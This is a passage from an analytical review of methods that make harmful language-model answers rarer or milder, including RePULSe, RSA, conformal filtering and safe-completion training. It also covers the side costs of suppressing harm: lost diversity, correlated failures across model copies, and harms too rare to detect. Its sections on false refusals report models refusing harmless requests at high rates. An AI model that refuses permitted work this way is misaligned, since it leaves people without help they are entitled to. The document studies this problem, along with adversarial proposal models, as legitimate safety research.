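Setting w to 0 gives ordinary training. The researchers trained the proposal with a loss that rewards covering many kinds of bad answer, because a proposal that kept producing the same kind would leave the others uncorrected.

In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. An answer counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. With so few possible answers, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad answer exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress, as the 1/p calculation would suggest. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward, here a score for non-toxicity, was nearly identical for all methods.

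That result passes the equal-average test, but the test is easy to pass when the harm is rare. Suppose bad answers score 10 points below the rest, and training cuts their probability from 0.001 to 0.00001. The average reward rises by about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues measured the average from 500 samples, too few to detect a difference that small. The matching averages do show that suppressing the bad answers did not noticeably damage the other ones.

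The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with answers of up to 100. Both models were trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some adversarial. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold near the bottom of the scale, such as −5 when rewards ranged from about −7 to 7.

RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. They varied each method's settings and plotted each resulting model's average penalised reward against its share of bad answers. For the Llama model, RePULSe gave better trade-offs between them than ordinary RLHF or RLHF with an extra penalty on low rewards. For SmolLM, it did so only where bad answers were already rare. The conclusions were similar when the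 researchers used the tail average instead of the share of bad answers.

This is the most direct test among these training papers, because it compares tails at similar average returns and includes baselines that try to reduce the tail in simpler ways. RePULSe outperformed even a baseline that used the same extra loss but sampled from the main model instead of a proposal, so the gain seems to come from finding bad answers more often, as the theory predicts. However, average return does not measure average harm, because these reward models judge general quality and the return includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

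The Llama test couldn't show whether a harm became rarer than about one in 3,000 answers, because it used only 10,000 answers from each trained model (four for each of 2,500 new prompts). The test also used the reward model from training to identify bad answers. If that reward model scored a harmful answer highly, training wouldn't correct it and the test wouldn't count it as a failure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten new prompts that an automated search had altered to provoke bad answers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if any answer was bad. RePULSe appeared to reduce the failure rate, but ten prompts allow only a rough comparison.

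RePULSe's main drawback is the computing time it needs. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, ordinary training kept improving for longer, and baselines with the full number of updates did far better than RePULSe with half as many. They expect RePULSe to do better if both methods train for long enough, but they haven't shown this. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time would have to decide when ordinary training has slowed enough to make switching to RePULSe worthwhile.

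The method may also be hard to apply to a well-trained model, because a proposal model that starts from it will rarely produce a bad answer to learn from. If the method does work on a capable model, the developer will have built a proposal model that specialises in harmful answers, which is itself a hazard. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could steal or leak it.

### Applying the risk measure token by token

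*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of once to the finished answer, which can give a very different result. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each independently bad half the time, and its severity is 1 if both are bad and 0 otherwise. A quarter of answers are harmful, so the worst half of answers has a mean severity of 0.5. When the same measure is applied token by token, the worst half of second tokens after a bad first token has a severity of 1. The worst half of first tokens are the bad ones, so the token-by-token value for the whole answer is also 1.

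A token-by-token measure is more cautious, but it differs from the mean severity of the worst answers, so a developer who optimises it can't assume that this mean will improve by the same amount.

The method, called RSA, trains in two stages on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Human annotators have marked which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is less harmful. The software first trains the model on the helpfulness labels. It then trains that model on the harmlessness labels with the loss

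−E[log σ(u − w·δ)]

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term u is large when the new model favours the safer answer more strongly than the first-stage model did. The term δ compares how far the two models have drifted apart along each answer, and w is its weight. In an optional last step, the researchers average the parameters of the first-stage and second-stage models to balance helpfulness against safety.

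In this loss, the risk measure applies to δ, the drift between two models' token probabilities, rather than to a severity score. A large drift might lead to harmful text, but it might also be a harmless change of style.

RSA also trains the model on a fixed dataset of about 27,000 pairs instead of having it sample its own answers. Zhao and colleagues note that training on fixed pairs may fail to prevent bad answers that are rare or absent in the data. RSA does not search for those answers, so its effect on them depends on how well the training generalises.

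The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and had DeepSeek-R1 score its answers to 129 prompts testing helpfulness and 83 designed to provoke harm. They compared RSA with several methods, including SACPO, which uses the same two training stages but no risk measure. RSA gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, each measured by how often a trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

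Their claim about the tail rests on box plots of the harmlessness scores, which show a narrower spread for RSA than for the baselines. The plots divide the 83 prompts into eight kinds of harm, about ten prompts each, so each box summarises only about ten answers unless the researchers sampled each prompt several times. The main comparison doesn't include a tail average or hold average harm equal across the methods.

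RSA's worst harmful answers could be as severe as SACPO's and its scores could still look more consistent, simply because the judge scored SACPO's rambling text erratically. The version of SACPO in the box plots averages two models' parameters, and Zhang and colleagues report that SACPO produced incoherent endings. At some settings, its answers to the helpfulness prompts averaged nearly twice the length of RSA's longest average.

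Another test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a set of 569 multi-turn interactions. RSA recognised 81% of the harmful cases and correctly judged 49% of the safe ones to be safe, compared with 83% and 23% for SACPO. These figures measure how well a model detects harm in interactions it is shown, and a model that does this well could still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

### Filtering the answers instead of changing the model

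A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and reject its worst answers before a user sees them. Chen and colleagues show how to set the rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee on the tail average. They call the method conformal because it belongs to a family that uses a labelled sample to calibrate any kind of system.

The developer samples prompts, generates a set of candidate answers to each, and has both people and an automatic scorer rate how harmful the answers are. For each threshold on the automatic score, the developer keeps the answers below it and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. The tail average of these worst ratings rises as the threshold becomes more permissive. The developer then picks the most permissive threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the tail average still meets the target.

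With n prompts and a tail fraction α, the 95% upper limit is

measured tail average + 1.645 · SD(max(r_i, q)) / (α √n)

where r_i is the worst accepted rating for prompt i and q is the rating at the edge of the tail. For 6,000 prompts, a tail of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.05, the added margin is about 0.011. To guarantee a tail average of 0.25, the developer would therefore need a measured value of 0.239 or less.

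In use, the software keeps sampling answers until one scores below the threshold. If a fraction a of the answers to a prompt would pass, this takes 1/a tries on average. A few difficult prompts can therefore account for much of the sampling. If every answer passes for 99 prompts in 100, but only 1% of answers pass for the other, the average number of tries nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.99. The software can also stop and refuse, which counts as zero harm but may be a false refusal.

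The guarantee doesn't require the language model to be good or the automatic scorer to agree with people. A poor scorer raises the number of rejected answers instead of breaking the guarantee. But the guarantee does depend on other conditions:

- The prompts in use must come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and the calibration prompts must be independent draws from it.
- The human ratings must be the right measure of harm, and must have a fixed upper limit.
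- The answer must come from the set of candidates that the guarantee covers. If every candidate fails, the software should refuse, because an answer from further sampling falls outside that set.
- For the main version, the sample must be large, since the proof holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Two more cautious versions are valid for any sample size, but they reject more answers.

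Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B. The toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and copies of it retrained to be biased served as the automatic scorers. In the least accurate case, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57. The researchers calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with tails of 50%, 25% and 10% and targets from 0.15 to 0.35. All three versions of the method met the targets on average, and the main version needed the fewest samples. More accurate scorers reduced the number of samples needed.

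The experiment doesn't compare the filtered model with another model that has the same average toxicity. With an accurate scorer, though, the filtered model should almost automatically have the less severe tail of the two, because the method removes the most severe answers first. In the example at the start of this section, a filter that removed every answer with a severity of 1 and sampled replacements would lower the mean severity from 0.05 to 0.0404 and the mean of the worst 1% from 1 to 0.2. With a scorer that ranked harmful answers badly, the method would lose much of this advantage, because it would have to reject many mild answers to catch the severe ones.

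These tests also do not target the rarest harms. If the worst 10% of answers are guaranteed a mean severity of at most 0.25, 2.5% of all answers can still have the maximum severity of 1. A calibration set would need 10,000 prompts to include, on average, one answer from the worst 0.01%, and many more to estimate that tail's mean severity.

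## What is lost when variance or the tail is suppressed

A filter that refuses whenever every candidate answer fails will sometimes refuse a harmless request, and training that makes a model more cautious can do the same. Suppressing variance or the tail by any method may also make answers less varied, make copies of a model fail together, and leave the remaining harms too rare for tests to find.

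### Refusing harmless requests

A model has to classify requests as dangerous or harmless from their wording, and some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each sensitive request a danger score and refuses any request that scores above a cutoff. Suppose also that harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

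| Cutoff | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.67 | 1% | 25% |
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

Moving the cutoff to make harm rarer also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. If the model could tell harmless and harmful requests apart better, with averages of 0 and 5, it could answer only 0.1% of harmful requests while refusing 2.8% of harmless ones. False refusals therefore depend on both how cautious a model is and how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

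In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured false refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" an exam. They fine-tuned small Llama models on 100,000 examples each and varied the share that taught safety. The false refusal rate rose from 63% when none of the examples taught safety to 74% when a tenth did, 84% when 40% did and 97% when all did.

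The trend is more informative than the level, because the rate was 63% even without any safety examples, so something else must have caused it. The paper also defines the rate unusually, as the "precision" of refusing harmless prompts, and the model had only a billion parameters.

The researchers blame repetitive training data. Safety examples pair many different requests with nearly the same refusal, so a model can learn the refusal without learning which requests need it. In the most repetitive of three safety datasets, only 4.8% of two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general data. The researchers added a penalty that discourages the model's internal activations from varying mainly along a few directions. (This is separate from the variance of outputs.) False refusals fell by 35 percentage points, and the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts, which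 suggests that many of the false refusals were avoidable.

False refusals can also stay rare while harm falls sharply. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from a LLaMA-7B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. At temperature 1, it answered 20%, 58% and 91% of the requests in three harmful sets. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, these rates fell to 1.5%, 11% and 2.4%. The DPO model's false refusal rate never exceeded 2.2%.

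These results are compatible with the high rates on XSTest, because Janiak and colleagues used ordinary harmless prompts, few of which sound dangerous. A developer who measures false refusals only on ordinary prompts can miss most of them. Even on these prompts, false refusals rose steeply when PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, moved the model too far from its starting point, so the researchers increased the penalty on such movement.

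### Making failures milder

A developer can also lower the tail by making the remaining harmful answers less severe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based mainly on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

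Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. A general overview, or a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative, gets more.

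The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and drew four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Between the two smaller models, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and kept it about the same on the others.

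GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all its answers that were unsafe and at least moderately harmful must have been at least 65% lower than o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

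The controlled comparison is better evidence about the method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The safe-completion model's answers received the lowest safety rating a third less often than the refusal-trained model's. Reviewers also found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and preferred the refusal-trained model's answer on helpfulness 30% of the time.

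This suggests that training can reduce severe answers without making a model less useful, but the paper gives no false refusal rate. A bare refusal scores 1 on its four-point helpfulness scale, and average helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly, so a large rise in false refusals is unlikely. There could still have been a few more refusals if other answers improved.

The reward can also favour a mild violation over a safe answer. Suppose a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, while a version with slightly too much detail has h = 0.9 and s = 0.7. The rewards are 0.60 and 0.63, so training favours the more detailed version. This might explain why the safe-completion model in the controlled comparison did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. If so, the harm rate on those requests rose while the severity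 of failures fell, and a yes/no label would show only the rise.

Some later research keeps the decision to refuse and changes what the refusal contains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Suppressing what a judge mistakes for harm

Some harmless text gets a high harm score because of who wrote it or what it is about. Researchers found in 2021 that language models covered minority dialects and topics less well after being made less toxic. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on output diversity, cites 2025 research in which reward models trained for safety still penalised African American English.

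Training on the tail could make this worse. Suppose a tenth of a model's harmless answers are in a minority dialect, and the judge gives the highest severity score to 10% of these dialect answers but to only 1% of the other harmless answers. Dialect answers would then make up 53% of the harmless answers in the tail. Training only on the tail would concentrate on these mistakes, whereas ordinary training would spread its effect over all the answers.

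If the same judge scores the model before and after training, the tail would improve as the dialect disappears, and the training would look successful. To detect the loss, a developer needs a separate set of harmless texts in the dialect to check that the model can still write such texts and respond to them normally.

### Less varied answers

In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman measure how far alignment, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, narrows its answers. Their measure is the branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step:

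branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, and the branching factor expresses it as a number of equally likely options. In the Llama models, which were the main ones tested, alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for the first five tokens, the number of equally likely openings would fall from about 250,000 to between two and three.

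The opening tokens may account for much of the drop in branching factor. When the researchers had a small aligned model supply occasional words to a raw model, mostly near the start, the raw model's branching factor also dropped. They suggest that alignment mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even the raw model has few likely continuations. Refusals may work similarly, since they also tend to begin with stock phrases.

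None of this shows that making a model safer causes the narrowing, because alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, use a particular style and give correct answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to separate the removal of bad answers from the loss of good ones. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, drew 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two fully trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the raw model's diversity.

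On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers also measured the diversity of the correct answers alone. On HumanEval, the coding test, less than 10% of the lost diversity was among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. The share among correct answers was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Researchers could do the same calculation for harm by comparing the diversity of all answers with that of the harmless ones. When harm is rare, removing it should hardly affect diversity. The ideal change deletes the harmful answers and scales up the rest:

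P_new(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − p) if y is harmless, and 0 if it is harmful

With p = 0.01, removing the harmful answers makes every harmless answer about 1% more probable and leaves their relative probabilities the same. No group of answers gains or loses more than one percentage point. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes the same target for training on reasoning problems, with incorrect answers in place of harmful ones. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one is closest to the original model. Removing rare harmful answers therefore requires a far smaller loss of variety than Yang and colleagues measured.

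Actual training can miss this target because rewards also differ among harmless answers. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), apart from a constant, where r is the answer's reward. Suppose two harmless answers are equally likely at first, but one has a reward 0.1 higher because it is blander. With β = 0.02, the blander answer becomes e^5 (about 148) times as likely as the other, which nearly vanishes.

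A yes/no harm label would give two acceptable answers the same reward, so it would not change their relative probabilities. A graded severity score might change them, since it can rate one answer slightly safer than the other. But developers need graded scores to target the most severe answers. One compromise is to give the same score to every answer below some severity.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) proposes another way to control the narrowing. The method sets a target for how often different perspectives should appear and otherwise maximises reward as usual. The paper proves that the best solution changes only the frequency of each perspective and leaves the relative probabilities of answers within a perspective as ordinary training would have them. If the perspectives were replaced with "harmful" and "harmless", a developer could make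 harmful answers less frequent without further narrowing the harmless ones. But the result protects only the variety that ordinary training would have left, and the proof assumes that each answer's probability can change freely, whereas in a real model a change to one answer affects many others.

Dierking and colleagues trained three models to always choose one side, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about cultural values. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also stopped taking the other side when told to, and mostly could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it, both side effects of the training.

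If training against harm had the same effect, a model that never wrote hateful text might become worse at identifying it for a content moderator. This is only an analogy, because the experiments concern legitimate disagreements. The loss was also largely reversible. In the Llama model, a small amount of training on recognition questions raised both recognition and the ability to take the other side from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its new default.

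The researchers also observe that users don't necessarily need a model to vary its stance when they repeat a request. It matters more that different perspectives appear across the many prompts where they are relevant. A developer could therefore lose little by reducing within-prompt variance on such topics, provided that the answers still varied between prompts.

Reducing variety can also be worthwhile. On creative writing, the two fully trained Olmo models lost 63% of the raw model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. This tradeoff benefits someone who wants one good story, but it might not benefit a website that publishes thousands. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a position paper, says that researchers have understudied how to make AI safe without making it uniform.

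### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs N copies of a model, each with a probability p of failing at some task. If r is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, the variance of the number of failures is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The first part, N p(1 − p), is the variance for independent copies. The rest comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies, each of which adds r p(1 − p). With 1,000 copies and p = 0.01, the average number of failures is always 10, but the spread depends heavily on r:

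| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. With a correlation of 1, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail and a 99% chance that none do.

The correlation is closely related to the split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance. If every copy receives the same randomly chosen prompt and samples its own answer, then

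r = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

where p is now the per-prompt harm probability and m the harm rate. This is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, so it is 0 for model A, which has the same small risk on every prompt, and 1 for model B, which always fails on one prompt in 100. If a developer makes each prompt's answers more consistent without lowering the harm rate, copies that face the same prompt become more likely to fail together.

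Copies share failures only when they receive the same prompt. If a thousand copies of model B each receive a separate random prompt, they fail independently, even though the model is deterministic. Shared failures are therefore mainly a danger when many copies react to the same event or instruction. Even then, r may be slightly below 1, since Larsen found that some answers change between runs at temperature 0.

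Whether shared failures are worse depends on how total damage grows with the number of failures. Suppose a hospital network runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of making a bad decision, and can correct up to 50 bad decisions at once. If the copies fail independently, the network will almost never face more than 50, but if they all fail together, it will face 1,000 in 1% of cases. If a single failure is enough for a disaster, shared failures are safer, because they occur only 1% of the time, while independent copies will almost certainly produce at least one failure. If each failure adds the same amount of damage, the correlation doesn't affect the expected total.

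Copies of a model that share failures are also less useful for checking each other. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved from taking the majority answer of 16 samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 24% for the raw model but only 0.4% for the fully trained reasoning model. Much of that difference arises because the trained model already answered 93% of problems correctly on one try. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra provide a fairer comparison. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

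On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception itself.

These experiments concern correct answers from repeated samples of one model. There is some evidence that harmful failures are not widely shared across different models. Luo and colleagues found that the requests that produced harm differed among three small models much more than chance would explain, so a second model might catch failures that another copy of the first would miss. But Karouzos and colleagues cite research that found similar outputs across many families of aligned models. Models with similar outputs don't necessarily share harmful failures, but the similarity is a reason to measure the overlap in failures before relying on a second model as a check.

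### Harms too rare for a test to find

A harm that occurs once in a million answers has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 answers, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Even in a sample of roughly 36,000 answers, the number Yuan and colleagues drew from each model, its chance of appearing is less than 4%. A developer whose training makes a harm this rare may therefore believe that the training has eliminated it.

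The benefit of making a harm rarer is usually much larger than the drawback of making the remaining cases harder to detect. Lowering p from one in 1,000 to one in a million prevents 99.9% of the harms, whether or not anyone can detect the rest. Deliberately leaving a harm common enough to find makes sense only if finding it leads to a better outcome than suppressing it would.

Suppose each answer has probability p of containing a particular harm, and a developer samples 1,000 answers before release and completely removes the harm if it appears even once. The expected number of harmful answers over a billion requests after release is then 10^9 × p(1 − p)^1,000.

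| p before the test | Chance that the test finds the harm | Expected harms without a test | Expected harms with the test and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 10 million | 430 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1 million | 370,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The expected number of harms, in the last column, is highest near p = 1/n, where n is the number of answers in the test. At that level, a harm is rare enough that the test misses it fairly often, but still common in use. On these assumptions, partial suppression can therefore be worse than none. Training that lowers p from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the expected number of harms from 430 to 370,000, while training that lowers p to one in a million would leave about 1,000.

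Assuming complete removal is optimistic. If the developer responds to finding the harm only by applying the same training that would have lowered p to one in a million, about 1,000 harms will remain with or without the discovery. Finding the harm helps when it lets the developer identify and fix its cause, such as a kind of request missing from the safety data.

A developer can suppress the harm and still keep most of this value by testing the model both before and after the suppressing training. A harm with p = 0.01 will almost certainly appear in the first test, and the prompts that produced it are the ones to sample most heavily in the second.
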